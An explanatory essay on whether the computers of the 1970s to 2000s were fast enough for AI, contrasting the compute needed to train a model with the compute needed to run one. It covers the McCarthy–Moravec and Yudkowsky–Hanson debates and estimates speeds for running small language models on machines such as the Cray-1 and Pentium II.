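# Training versus inference compute in judging whether older computers were adequate for AI

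## What was claimed about old computers, and how training differs from running

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to write computer programs that solve problems and achieve goals as people do. Since the field's early decades, researchers have disagreed about whether slow computers or missing ideas held it back. A finished AI system needs far less computation to answer a question than it took to produce. The enormous amount of computation used to produce the systems of the 2020s seems to support the first explanation, but whether old computers were "fast enough" for AI depends a good deal on whether one means producing a system or running it.

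John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named the field and founded Stanford's AI laboratory, thought AI was held back by a lack of ideas. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, a set of questions and answers for laymen, McCarthy (2007) gave his opinion that the computers of 30 years earlier were "fast enough if only we knew how to program them". He noted that some people think AI requires much faster computers as well as new ideas.

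The year that sentence refers to depends on the version of the article, because McCarthy revised the article several times without changing the wording. In the November 2007 version, the 30 years go back to about 1977. *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2000), a reprint of the version of 4 April 2000, has the same sentence word for word, so there they go back to about 1970. The November 1999 version, *What is AI?* (McCarthy, 1999), survives in a clumsy retranslation, but its answer is recognisably the same and refers to about 1969.

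*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) is an unsigned file dated 29 May, stored under McCarthy's initials and almost certainly his. The writer thought that "present computers well enough programmed" could achieve human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision. So by 1976 McCarthy already held this view about the computers of the time, rather than coming to it in old age.

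McCarthy argued that computers had plenty of speed and memory but could only do what programmers understood well enough to write down. If a computer needed a great deal of computation to match a person, he took this as proof that its programmers did not understand the mechanism involved. His example was chess, where programs had reached grandmaster level by substituting computation for understanding. He expected that better understanding would lead to programs that played at human strength with far less computation.

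That inference has a gap, because a huge computation may show that nobody has found a method that needs little compute, but it doesn't show that such a method exists.

### Moravec's case for raw power

Hans Moravec, then a graduate student in McCarthy's laboratory, complained in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976) that researchers were spending their effort on finding answers that needed little computation "even where there is no evidence that they exist". He estimated that existing computers fell short by a factor of about a million, a figure he reached in two ways.

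Moravec based one estimate on the eye. The human optic nerve has about a million fibres, which he treated as a picture of a million pixels, refreshed ten times a second. He judged the visual cortex to be about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation on the picture, such as sharpening an edge. Multiplying these figures gives 10 billion pixel operations a second. The laboratory's computer, a time-shared PDP-10 mainframe from Digital Equipment Corporation, took 160 seconds to apply one such operation to a million pixels, even with carefully hand-written code. It was therefore too slow by a factor of 1.6 million. Moravec reduced this to 100,000, on the grounds that a clever program need not apply every operation to every part of every picture.

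The other method compared how many different states the brain and the computer could reach in a second. Moravec assumed 40 billion neurons, each either firing or silent and able to change every thousandth of a second, which comes to 40 trillion bits a second. For the PDP-10 he got at most about 10 million, a few million times less, and he rounded the ratio to one million. Time-sharing, a high-level language and an interpreter could reduce a single researcher's share of the machine to 10,000 bits a second.

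These are rough estimates, and Moravec admitted that some of the assumptions could be disputed. The brain figure counts all possible changes in every neuron as useful work, though surely not all of them are.

In his comments on Moravec's essay, McCarthy doubted that the ideas of 1976 would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He also called "simply false" Moravec's claim that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known. By Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 needs about 160,000 seconds, a little under two days, to process a million-pixel picture fully. The newer KL-10 would need 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so McCarthy argued that if a brute-force solution to vision existed, somebody ought to be able to demonstrate it, even if only slowly.

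A slow computer can still prove that a program works, but it makes the program harder to find, because a hundred attempts at two days each take more than half a year. Moravec's essay made a similar point: with more computing power, researchers could compare competing schemes by experiment, and the results would suggest improvements. He compared this to flight, which is very difficult without enough engine power for the weight. With enough power, he argued, even a badly shaped aeroplane will fly, and designers can best refine its shape once they have some experience with such machines.

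In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, McCarthy conceded that the shortest path to AI "may well include the million-fold increase in processing power" that Moravec wanted. The two men therefore differed more in temperament than in logic, since one can believe both that a 1976 computer could have run an intelligent program and that nobody would have found the program without much better computers.

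Moravec thought the gap could close within a decade, but by 1998, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, he expected cheap machines to match the brain in the 2020s. He never accepted McCarthy's view. In a later piece, *Ripples and Puddles*, he conceded that this view could seem plausible for reasoning but called it preposterous for sensing, since human eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second.

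### Yudkowsky's desktop computers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of advanced AI, made a similar claim about later and faster machines. In a comment of 2 December 2008, he suspected that one could build a mind roughly as formidable as a human one on a desktop computer of the day, "or maybe even a desktop computer from 1996". He added that a superintelligent designer could probably manage with something substantially smaller. The comment appears on page 257 of his collected debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly machine intelligence might arrive.

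His two reasons were that evolution had not, in his view, designed the brain very cleverly, and that neurons fire only about a hundred times a second, which must force the brain to use very inefficient methods. He called the estimate a "very rough eyeball estimate, no real numbers behind it", and it should be quoted with that remark.

In a later exchange, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked Yudkowsky how much improvement people could get from existing hardware through better algorithms alone. Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence could probably get human-equivalent intelligence, at human speed, out of a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He thought the best humans could do might be to achieve it on a home computer from 1995, and he didn't know whether getting fairly close to that would take more like a hundred years or a thousand. People tend to leave out this timescale when they repeat the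 claim. Yudkowsky was describing what the hardware permits in the very long run, and he didn't suggest that programmers in 1995 were anywhere near achieving it.

*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023; AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), which quotes this exchange, objects to the 286 because of its limited memory. The chip can address only 16 megabytes, which may be too little to store the knowledge needed for a world as complicated as ours, however clever the designer. The chip is also too slow to make up for this by working things out afresh each time.

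Speed is also a problem for vision, although a less decisive one. A 286 running at 12.5 megahertz takes 13 clock cycles to multiply two whole numbers and 7 to add them. A simple filter that does nine of each per pixel needs over a second for one small greyscale picture of 320 by 240 pixels, which is too slow for catching a ball. But a program can find the ball by checking one pixel in sixteen, then process only a small window around it. McCarthy made much the same argument in 1976, when he said that Moravec should have reduced his estimate of the computing needed by more, because not every operation has to be applied everywhere.

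*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective on the debate's predictions, treats the desktop estimate as part of a general belief that algorithms matter much more than computation, and finds that belief quite wrong. Its main example is AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program usually seen as the start of the present era of AI. AlexNet's makers wrote their code for graphics chips, which let them train a much larger network than they otherwise could have, in about a week. The retrospective also reports that the computation researchers used for such projects doubled every six months over the next eight years.

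This is good evidence against the general belief but weaker evidence against the estimate on page 257, because AlexNet's week on graphics chips was spent training the program, while Yudkowsky was guessing what machine could run a finished mind.

### Training and running

McCarthy pictured a program that people would write. He also discussed a "child machine" that would learn from reading and experience, and thought that somebody would eventually make it work, but programs of his day did not understand language well enough to learn much by reading. Today's leading systems did learn by reading, so they need compute for training as well as for running, while a handwritten program needs it more or less only for running.

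A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, is a very long formula that takes in text and predicts what comes next. The text goes in and out as tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. The formula contains adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights, and everything the model has learned is in their values. Small models have millions of parameters, and large ones have hundreds of billions or more.

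Training is the computation that sets those values. They start out random, so the model's first predictions are gibberish. The training program feeds in a stretch of real text, compares the model's prediction for each next token with the token that actually follows, and calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each parameter would have improved the prediction. It makes those adjustments and repeats the process with more text. After billions or trillions of tokens, the predictions are good and the developers stop training.

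Running the model, which researchers call inference, leaves the parameters fixed, so no learning takes place. The program puts the user's text through the formula, gets a next token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Anyone with a copy of the parameters can run the model without repeating the training.

The usual measure of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation (an addition or a multiplication, say) on decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these that a machine does each second. Two rules of thumb give the cost of both jobs for a model with N parameters that trains on D tokens:

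- Training takes about 6ND FLOP in total.
- Running takes about 2N FLOP for each token.

Both come from simple counting. The formula consists mostly of weighted sums, which multiply each input by a parameter and add up the results. A layer with three inputs and two outputs has six parameters, and each requires one multiplication and roughly one addition, so the layer takes about 12 operations. For a whole model with N parameters, that comes to about 2N FLOP per token.

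Training includes this forward pass because the error is calculated from the model's prediction. The program then works backwards through the layers, doing two more calculations at each, both about as large as the forward one. The first finds how the error depends on the layer's parameters, which determines how to adjust them. The second finds how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which lets the program repeat the process one layer further back. These calculations add 4N operations to the forward pass's 2N, making 6N per token and 6ND for training on D tokens.

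Training a model takes about 6ND operations, and generating one token with it takes about 2N. Training therefore takes as much compute as generating 3D tokens, whatever the model's size.

Training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. Generating one token with it takes 2 × 10^9 FLOP, so training takes as much computation as generating 60 billion tokens. A computer just fast enough to run this model at one token a second would need 60 billion seconds, or about 1,900 years, to train it, even if it had enough memory and worked as efficiently at both jobs.

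The rules are approximate. They leave out the work of relating each token to the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. Some models use only part of their parameters for any one token, so for those models N should count only the parameters in use. If training goes through the same text twice, D counts it twice. These details make little difference when 3D is in the tens of billions.

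The 3D ratio, however, applies to a particular way of learning. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* estimates that the ratio of training compute to running compute is about ten million times lower for human brains than for an extrapolation from the language models of the time. The essay has no great explanation for the difference. Still, people learn from far less data than a language model does, so 3D shouldn't be taken as a law about minds.

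### The machines

Memory matters as well as speed, because a computer has to store all those parameters and read them again for every token. The table lists memory and speed for the machines the old claims refer to and, for comparison, some larger ones.

| Machine | Year | Peak speed | Main memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDP-10 (KA-10 processor) | in use in 1976 | about 10^6 instructions/s | 1.2 MB |
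| Cray-1 supercomputer | 1976 | 1.6 × 10^8 FLOP/s | 8 MB |
| Home PC, 100 MHz Pentium | 1995 | 10^8 FLOP/s | 8–16 MB |
| PC, 350 MHz Pentium II | 1998 | 3.5 × 10^8 FLOP/s | 64–128 MB |
| ASCI Red supercomputer | 1997 | 1.8 × 10^12 FLOP/s | 0.6 TB |
| BlueGene/L supercomputer | 2005 | 3.7 × 10^14 FLOP/s | 32 TB |
| Nvidia B200, one AI chip | 2024 | 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s | about 190 GB |

The PDP-10 figures are Moravec's (he gave the memory as 9.4 million bits). His speed figure counts instructions of every kind, and decimal arithmetic was slower. The other rows are uncited nominal values, rounded and accurate to perhaps a factor of two. The PC values assume one operation per clock cycle and a typical amount of memory. The B200's speed is for 16-bit numbers, which are enough for most AI work, while the supercomputers' ratings are for 64-bit numbers. Real programs usually run well below peak speed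 on all of these machines.

The Cray-1 and the 1995 home PC were nearly equal, with roughly 10^8 FLOP/s and 10 megabytes of memory each. If McCarthy's "30 years ago" means 1977 and includes the best computer then on sale, he and Yudkowsky were talking about nearly the same amount of hardware. If he meant only the PDP-10 he had at hand, his claim is bolder, because that machine was about a hundred times slower than the Cray-1 and had about a seventh of the memory.

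## Three things "fast enough" can mean

Suppose a computer laboratory in 1977 or 1997 receives a tape holding the finished weights of an AI model, with instructions for running them. Nobody there knows how the sender produced the weights. If the staff load the tape and get intelligent answers, their computer was in one sense already fast enough for AI. But they may not have been able to produce those weights on it, or even to work out what kind of program to look for.

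A computer can therefore be fast enough for some ability, such as doing research as well as a person, in three senses:

- It is enough to run the ability if some finished program with that ability would work on it at a usable speed, whether or not anybody has the program.
- It is enough to train the ability if it could produce such a program by a known learning method in a tolerable time. The method may be one that nobody knew when the machine was new.
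- It is enough to discover the ability if researchers of the day could have used it to find both the method and the program, failed experiments included.

### With and without the tape

With the tape, the laboratory can run the model and copy it to every similar machine. Many scientists are now in much the same position. According to *PRAISE* (2026), a guide to using published AI models, someone who has the trained model can use it without matching the developer's computers, as long as they don't need to retrain it. A commenter on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group, pointed out that a single training run could make an ability that nobody had before available to anyone with the weights.

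The staff would also learn something about the method, because instructions for running a model describe its design. If the model could do research, they could use it to help design better computers. In their 2008 debate, Yudkowsky asked Hanson whether chips would have improved at the same pace if the computers of 1970 could have run a human-equivalent researcher in real time. Presumably chips would have improved faster. A good enough tape might therefore greatly increase what the laboratory could discover from then on, but it is not evidence of what the staff could have discovered without it.

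Without the tape, they would have to train the model. Training on D tokens takes as much compute as generating 3D tokens, so a machine that generates r tokens a second needs about 3D/r seconds to do it. Say the 1977 machine runs the model at ten tokens a second, about twice as fast as most people read, and the sender trained it on a trillion tokens. (Meta trained its LLaMA models on trillions, according to the abstract quoted in Willison's 2023 blog post *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*.) Training would take 3 × 10^11 seconds, or about 9,500 years. If the laboratory is willing to wait one year, its computer is fast enough to run the model but about 10,000 times too slow to train it.

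The blogger Scott Alexander made the same comparison for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in a passage reproduced on the wiki page *Paul Christiano*. He estimated that training GPT-3 on the kind of computer that runs it would take tens to hundreds of years. But a machine that can train a model can normally run it too, because inference is computationally a subset of training, as an article in the magazine ACM Queue puts it.

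Training and inference don't have to use the same machine. The supercomputer ASCI Red had a peak speed about 18,000 times that of a 1995 home PC. In principle, a laboratory with ASCI Red in 1997 could have spent about six months training a model that the PC would run at ten tokens a second. The model would be tiny, with about five million parameters, and the laboratory would have had to find a trillion tokens of text to train it on.

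### Training a model and discovering how to

In *ATTN/11* (2026), the programmer dbrll trained a transformer, the design behind today's language models, on a PDP-11/34A, a 1970s minicomputer. The model has 1,216 parameters and took five and a half minutes to learn to reverse a row of eight digits. So 1970s hardware was fast enough to train a transformer for this very small task, although the transformer was only introduced in 2017.

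Perhaps the idea simply hadn't occurred to anyone, so the four-decade delay doesn't prove the hardware was too weak for the discovery. But even repeating a known result took experiments. An early version would have needed about six and a half hours on the real machine. dbrll then tuned the size of the adjustments separately for different parts of the model, rewrote the program in assembly language and checked the arithmetic in a modern programming system before putting it on the old computer. Someone in 1975 would have needed similar trials, plus trials of designs that turned out worse, without knowing that any of them would work.

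A computer that takes a year to complete one successful training run may be fast enough to train a model, but a researcher with no other machine gets only about forty tries in a career. Failed experiments can be smaller than the final run, which helps. *Discovered, Not Designed* (2026) describes an automated search for better machine-learning methods that tests proposals on small subsets of the data and reserves full training for the promising ones. Even so, a complete search for better ways to train language models took thousands of GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics chip). At peak speeds, a Cray-1 would need well over 1,000 years to do what one Nvidia B200 does in an hour.

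Moravec worked through an example of the same problem in an exchange with Hanson, published in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). He imagined 1,000 researchers with a workstation each, and assumed that the computing power they could buy for the same money doubled every year. They would have enough for human-level AI in year 20. Spending the money on supercomputers for ten researchers would bring that forward to year 14, but Moravec didn't think ten people could get through enough trial and error by then. Hanson replied that the model was incomplete without the number of trials needed and the cost of each.

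It also matters who can use the machines. Moravec told Hanson that there were only a handful of supercomputers, mostly in laboratories designing nuclear weapons or at the National Security Agency, and that AI groups never had the money for one. A single Cray-1 is enough to show what the hardware of 1977 could run, but it can't help researchers discover AI unless they get time on it.

A reader of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* suggested sending other things back in time, to 2008. The reader thought modern AI chips might have let people invent today's methods only a little faster, while the paper that introduced the transformer would have let them get pretty far on the hardware they had. If so, researchers in 2008 lacked ideas more than computers. But the reader allowed that these researchers might also have bought or built faster hardware once they knew what to run on it, so even with the paper,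 they might still have needed more compute for training.

### Speed and memory

People who call an old machine fast enough seldom say how slowly a program may run and still count. As McCarthy noted, computers can be programmed to simulate any kind of machine. With enough storage and time, almost any computer could run the tape, so "enough to run" means little without a time limit. FeedBagel's *Transformer AI Model Successfully Runs on Commodore 64 with 25,000 Parameters* describes a hobby project that generates about one token every 60 seconds on a 1980s home computer. At that speed, a 100-word answer takes over two hours.

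The acceptable computing time depends on the purpose. In 1976, McCarthy was content with nearly two days of computing for one picture because he wanted a demonstration. dbrll called six and a half hours of training unacceptably long even by the standards of the 1970s, because many users shared those machines and their time was valuable.

The other condition is memory. At one byte per parameter, a Cray-1 with 8 megabytes can hold fewer than eight million parameters. If the tape holds more, the staff could keep the weights on disk and reread them for every token, but the program would run much more slowly.

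Training a model takes more memory than running it. dbrll's program stores three values for every parameter: a precise one, a shorter one for making predictions, and the adjustment due. Together these take 9.6 kilobytes, while the values for making predictions take 2.4. A lack of memory or other hardware can still prevent people from reproducing a model whose method is public. *PRAISE* cites a replication study in which researchers failed to reproduce seven of 30 published models because they couldn't realistically get the hardware.

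### The rescue argument

Since running a model is so much cheaper than training it, someone might try to rescue the old claims like this:

1. Some finished program with the required ability would run on the old machine.
2. A machine is adequate for AI if such a program would run on it.
3. So the old machine was adequate for AI.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion. Premise 1 amounts to the claim that a suitable tape could exist. Premise 2 is that a computer needs nothing more than this to count as adequate.

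Tests of trained models on old machines bear on premise 1, as do measurements of how much ability fits in a small model and how much a program improves by working longer on each problem. This evidence can confirm the premise more easily than refute it. One working program would prove it, but even if every model so far is too large or too weak, a better program might still exist. Refuting the premise would require showing that the ability itself needs more memory or operations than the machine can provide.

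Premise 2 is a choice of standard, so no measurement can show that it is false. But evidence about training compute, better learning methods and failed experiments shows how much the standard leaves out. The standard is reasonable for judging what the laboratory could do on the day the tape arrived, but it does little to explain why the laboratory had no AI before then. "Nobody had sent the tape" is true, but it leaves open what it takes to make such a tape and whether the computers of 1977 could have made one.

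### The 2023 exchange

A commenter briefly made this argument in 2023, under *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* on the discussion site LessWrong. By then, LLaMA and a program called llama.cpp had made it practical to run a fairly capable language model on a personal computer. The commenter thought the post had overlooked the difference between training and inference, and wrote that "thinking is cheap" compared with finding the right algorithm, including its weights. The commenter considered this only a slight point in Yudkowsky's favour and conceded that a desktop from 2008 couldn't run such a model.

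1a3orn, who wrote the post, didn't see why "a static and subhuman mind" on consumer hardware from 2023 should excuse Yudkowsky's claim about 2008, which was about a human-level mind and, by implication, one that learns. Apart from the 15 years between the two sets of hardware, the reply contains two objections, that the 2023 mind is less capable than a human and that it doesn't learn.

The objection about ability is that the tape doesn't hold the right kind of program. 1a3orn pointed out that the smallest LLaMA model, with 7 billion parameters, was much worse than the one with 65 billion, which was much worse than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. This counts against premise 1, but how strongly depends on the date. By May 2026, the technology blog Tao of Mac (2026) judged it "entirely feasible" to run a decently useful downloadable model on a laptop. That makes the word "subhuman" somewhat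 less apt, but it doesn't show that a desktop from 2008 could run such a model.

1a3orn also considered long-term learning a big part of intelligence. The laboratory could question its model from 1977 to 1997 without changing the weights that came on the tape. The model could use what the staff typed during a session but would lose it when the session ended. If the required ability includes learning, the tape has to hold a program that keeps adjusting its own weights.

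This would take about three times as much computation per token and, in dbrll's program, four times as much memory for the parameters. Both factors are small compared with the 10,000-fold difference between running and training in the 1977 example. The more serious difficulty is that known methods learn far less from each token than people do, so the objection is at least as much about missing methods as about slow hardware.

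Someone also replied in the thread that the size of language models doesn't tell us whether a mind designed in some other way could fit on consumer hardware. That's fair, but by the same reasoning, a language model running on a laptop is hardly evidence for Yudkowsky's view either.

### What each claim needed

For McCarthy's claim to be true, old computers had to be fast enough to run a program written by people who understood intelligence. Such a program needs little or no training, and the people writing it can discover much of what they need by thinking. McCarthy didn't suggest this would be quick. He reported that most researchers thought new fundamental ideas were necessary, and he compared the two main lines of research, studying people and studying the problems people face, to a race in which "both racers seem to be walking".

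The tape would show that McCarthy was right about the machines. It would give weaker support to his view that understanding was what researchers lacked, because someone can find weights by training without understanding the mechanisms inside them.

Yudkowsky's argument also required only that computers be fast enough to run an AI. In his 2008 essay *Hard Takeoff*, he argued that hardware had got so far ahead of theory that "we have incredibly fast computers we don't know how to use for thinking", and that getting AI right could therefore cause a sudden jump. This argument is about what happens once someone has the right program. Much later, in a remark quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, he attributed the field's reliance on huge amounts of compute to "cognitive limitations of the researchers rather than a basic fact about computer science". He added that such limitations are also facts,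 and often stable ones. So he could accept that real researchers need enormous computers to discover AI and still think that a small computer could run it.

Moravec's complaint was about discovery. In his 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he wrote that the shortage of computing power was "distorting our work" and causing researchers to misdirect their effort. But he got his figure of a million by comparing a computer with a working brain, so it estimates the computing power needed to run a mind. One can reject that figure and still agree with him about discovery, as McCarthy more or less did in his 1976 comments.

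## Running trained models on old machines: memory and speed

Suppose the laboratory with the tape knows how many parameters the model has. The staff can then work out in a few minutes whether their computer will run it, and roughly how fast. They need three figures for the machine:

- Its arithmetic speed. A model with N parameters takes about 2N operations per token, so operations per second divided by 2N is the most tokens per second that the processor can manage.
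- The size of its memory. N parameters at b bits each take up Nb/8 bytes, and the program needs some room of its own.
- Its memory bandwidth, the number of bytes that the memory delivers to the processor each second. The processor needs every weight once per token, so bandwidth divided by the size of the weights in bytes gives another upper limit on tokens per second.

When today's AI chips generate text for one user, memory bandwidth usually limits them more than arithmetic speed. An Nvidia B200 reads about 8 trillion bytes a second, or 4 trillion 16-bit weights. At two operations per weight, it does 8 trillion operations a second, 0.4% of its peak. Ordinary processors can face the same limit. Liu (2026) found in *Scaling llama.cpp on Neoverse N2* that text generation on a large server slowed down when processor cores had to fetch data from memory attached to a different group of cores.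 Fixing this raised the speed by up to 55%.

On a Cray-1, by contrast, arithmetic limits speed more than memory does. According to Sites's *An Analysis of the Cray-1 Computer*, the memory delivers one 64-bit word every 12.5 nanoseconds, or 640 MB a second. The processor produces at most 160 million results a second with its adder and multiplier both busy, and hand-written matrix routines at Los Alamos reached 140 million. With 4-bit weights, the memory could supply 1.28 billion weights a second, but the arithmetic units could use only 80 million.

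Storing each weight in fewer bits, which researchers call quantisation, makes room for a larger model on both machines. On a B200, it also speeds up generation, because there are fewer bytes to read. It doesn't speed up generation on a Cray-1, and the processor has to spend extra time unpacking the weights.

### When the model does not fit in memory

If part of the model has to stay on disk, the program rereads that part for every token, because producing each token uses all the layers.

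A Cray-1 disk delivers about 4.5 MB a second, roughly 1/140 the rate of the machine's memory. A model with 16 million parameters at 4 bits each just about fills the 8 MB of memory, and the arithmetic for one token takes 0.23 seconds at 140 million operations a second. If the model is twice as large, 8 MB of it has to stay on disk, and reading that part takes 1.8 seconds per token, which makes the larger model about eight times slower.

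Ordinary caching can make this worse. Many operating systems free up memory by discarding whatever the program used least recently. When a model is slightly too large for memory, that is always the layer the program will need next, so the computer rereads the whole model. The programmer can avoid this by keeping a fixed part of the model in memory.

The slowdown also occurs on modern computers. In *llamacpp logbook*, a user's notes on running language models at home, the first run of a 40 GB model is slow and keeps the disk fully busy. Later runs are much faster because the weights are still in memory.

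A program can make better use of a slow disk by working on several texts at once, since one reading of the weights then serves all of them. One reading can also serve all the tokens in the user's question, because the program knows them in advance and can process them together. The tokens of a single answer can't share a reading this way, because each depends on the one before.

### Models that people have run

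Most of the tests on old PCs use llama2.c, a program of about 700 lines that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2023. It runs models with the same design as Meta's Llama 2. Karpathy also trained very small models for it, using a collection of simple children's stories called TinyStories.

EXO Labs' *Running Llama on Windows 98* describes using a Llama model to generate stories on a Pentium II machine with a 350 MHz processor and 128 MB of memory. The company bought the machine on eBay for £118.88, compiled the program with a 26-year-old compiler and copied the weights over a network cable.

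Yeo (2025) adapted the same program to DOS, the operating system that home PCs used before Windows, and called the work "a simple weekend job". The DOS version needs an Intel 386 processor or newer, but the oldest machine he timed was a 486. The table lists some speeds from both projects and from the Commodore 64 project that FeedBagel described.

| Machine | Memory | Parameters | Tokens per second |
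|---|---|---|---|
| Commodore 64, 1 MHz (1982) | 64 KB | 25,000 | about 0.017 |
| 486 DX2, 66 MHz (early 1990s) | 32 MB | 260,000 | 2.08 |
| Pentium MMX, 200 MHz (1996) | 96 MB | 260,000 | 15.32 |
| Pentium MMX, 200 MHz (1996) | 96 MB | 15 million | 0.43 |
| Pentium II, 350 MHz (about 1998) | 128 MB | 260,000 | 39.31 |
| Pentium II, 350 MHz (about 1998) | 128 MB | 15 million | 1.03 |
| Pentium II, 350 MHz (about 1998) | 128 MB | 1 billion | 0.0093 (extrapolated) |
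| Pentium III, 667 MHz (2001) | 512 MB | 42 million | 0.89 |
| Pentium M, 1.7 GHz (2004) | 2 GB | 110 million | 1.71 |

The program stores each weight in four bytes, so the model with 15 million parameters takes up 60 MB. That explains why there is no figure for it on the 486, which has only 32 MB.

EXO Labs estimated the speed of the billion-parameter model without running it in full. The staff timed a piece of it that fitted into memory, measured how fast the disk could be read, and combined the two. Their estimate was 0.0093 tokens a second, or about 108 seconds per token and three hours for 100 tokens. This may be optimistic, because at four bytes per weight the disk would have to deliver about 37 MB a second, more than a typical home disk of 1998 could manage. EXO Labs doesn't give the number of bits per weight, and the estimate would be much more plausible at one byte each.

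The measured speeds are well below the processors' peak. Running a model with 15 million parameters, the Pentium II does about 31 million operations a second, or 0.09 operations per clock cycle. The 200 MHz Pentium does about 0.06 operations per cycle.

Some of that shortfall comes from the software. Yeo ran the same model at 11.55 tokens a second on a 2004 laptop and only 15.95 on a 2024 desktop. The desktop is far more powerful than that difference suggests, but a simple DOS program uses only one of its cores and none of the instructions that process many numbers at once. Even the Pentium MMX has instructions that multiply four small whole numbers at a time, but plain C code like this doesn't use them. A programmer who worked as hard on the Pentium as the Los Alamos staff did on the Cray could probably make these models run several times faster.

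A model writes nearly the same text on any computer, because the same weights give the same predictions apart from small rounding differences. The story in EXO Labs' screenshot, written by the 260,000-parameter model, has recognisable characters and dialogue but makes no sense. One character says, "I lost my broken broke in my cold rock". The 15-million-parameter model writes simple children's stories that are mostly coherent.

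The Commodore 64 model does worse. The discussion under adunk's *Soul Player C64* (2026) quotes the project's own warning that the model "will produce broken sentences", and one reader doubted that this counted as working. Another reader, commenting on a similar project under *Autoregressive Language Model on the 6502 Processor*, thought a Markov chain would almost certainly be better at this size. A Markov chain is a much older method that picks each word according to how often it followed the previous one or two words.

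Hackaday's *Modern AI On Vintage Hardware*, a report on the EXO test, describes tiny models as more promising if their job is narrow enough. The best example is HarryR's *Z80-μLM*, a program for the Z80, a processor from 1976. The model, the code and a chat screen fit into 40 KB. The program answers "YES" when asked whether it is a robot and "MAYBE" when asked whether it dreams. It also plays a guessing game in which it answers the player's questions about a secret topic. It largely ignores word order, so it can't reliably tell "open the door and turn on the lights" from "turn on the door and open the lights".

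SmolLM2, a much more capable model with 360 million parameters, has run on a laptop from about 2008 with a Celeron processor, 1 GB of memory and Windows XP. The programmer who tried it found that it conversed competently and could write poetry, and called it fast but gave no figure for its speed.

A good desktop from 2008 could probably have run the smallest LLaMA model. The commenter who defended Yudkowsky in 2023 conceded that such a machine couldn't run a model like LLaMA, but the smallest version has 7 billion parameters, which take up 3.5 GB at 4 bits each, and some desktops in 2008 had 8 GB of memory. Reading the parameters at a typical memory bandwidth of about 6 GB a second would take about 0.6 seconds per token. Each token also requires 14 billion operations, which a four-core processor of that year could do in about two seconds at a tenth of its peak speed. The concession was therefore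 unnecessary, although 1a3orn's objection that LLaMA was far from human-level still stands.

### Computers of the 1970s

Small computers of the 1970s can run neural networks, but only very small ones. dbrll's transformer on the PDP-11/34A reversed all ten rows of digits in its final test. A training step took about a second, and running the finished model takes less than that because each training step includes a prediction. The machine has no floating-point unit, so the program uses whole numbers and looks up exponentials in a table of 256 entries.

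Multiplication is the main difficulty on processors like these. The Commodore 64 takes about 2,400 clock cycles per parameter for each token, partly because its processor has no multiply instruction. HarryR avoided multiplication by limiting each weight to −2, −1, 0 or 1, so the program only adds a number, subtracts it once or twice, or skips it. It does this about 100,000 times for each character, which should take a few seconds at 4 MHz.

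EXO Labs has high hopes for a similar design called BitNet, in which every weight is −1, 0 or 1 and takes up about 1.58 bits. A Cray-1's 8 MB of memory could hold about 42 million such weights. Using these weights wouldn't make the machine much faster, because it can multiply and add at the same time.

McCarthy's own laboratory had a PDP-10 with about 1.2 MB of memory, enough for some two million parameters at 4 bits each. Its KA-10 processor takes about 10 microseconds per multiplication, so the two million needed for each token would take 20 seconds. Including additions and unpacking the 4-bit parameters, a token would take perhaps half a minute, and a 100-word answer over an hour. These times assume that nobody else was using the machine, which was rare. The PDP-10 could therefore have run a model somewhat larger than the one that produced the broken rock, but only fast enough for demonstrations.

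A Cray-1 could have done much better. Its memory could hold about 16 million parameters at 4 bits, or perhaps 14 million after making room for the program and its record of earlier tokens. A model with 14 million parameters needs 28 million operations per token. At the speed of the Los Alamos routines, the machine would generate five tokens a second, about as fast as most people read.

That speed assumes the weights are ready to use, but the Cray-1 has no instruction that works on 4-bit numbers. For each weight, the program has to shift the right bits into place, mask out the others and convert the result to the machine's number format. The Cray can apply each step to up to 64 weights with one instruction, and some of the steps can overlap with the multiplications. But the conversion needs the floating-point adder, which is already busy adding up the results, so two tokens a second is a safer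 guess. Long texts would slow generation further.

The Cray-1S, announced in 1979, raised the Cray-1's maximum memory to four million words, or 32 MB (Kolodzey 1981, *CRAY-1 Computer Technology*). That is enough for a model of about 60 million parameters, which would run at roughly one token a second, not counting the time to unpack the weights.

A billion-parameter model at 4 bits per weight takes up 500 MB, all of which a Cray-1 would have had to read from disk for each token. Reading from one disk at a time would take 111 seconds per token, or about three hours for 100 tokens, the same as EXO Labs' estimate for the Pentium II. Reading from eight disks at once would take 14 seconds per token, which is also how long the arithmetic takes, so 100 tokens would take about 25 minutes at best. Sites thought that the hardware could easily keep more than two disks busy but that doing so might be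 harder for the operating system, so using eight would have required some careful programming.

The best computer of 1977 was therefore fast enough to generate simple children's stories in real time, or to run a billion-parameter model if the user could wait until later in the day for the output. No known model of either kind is close to human-level.

### Home computers of the 1990s

The 100 MHz home PC of 1995 was nominally as fast as a Cray-1, but simple programs don't reach that speed. Halving the speed Yeo got on the 200 MHz Pentium gives about one token every five seconds for a model with 15 million parameters. The model would fit only on a PC with 16 MB of memory, and only with 4-bit weights. A 100-word story would take 11 minutes. Better code could perhaps cut that to three or four minutes, even with the extra work of unpacking the 4-bit weights.

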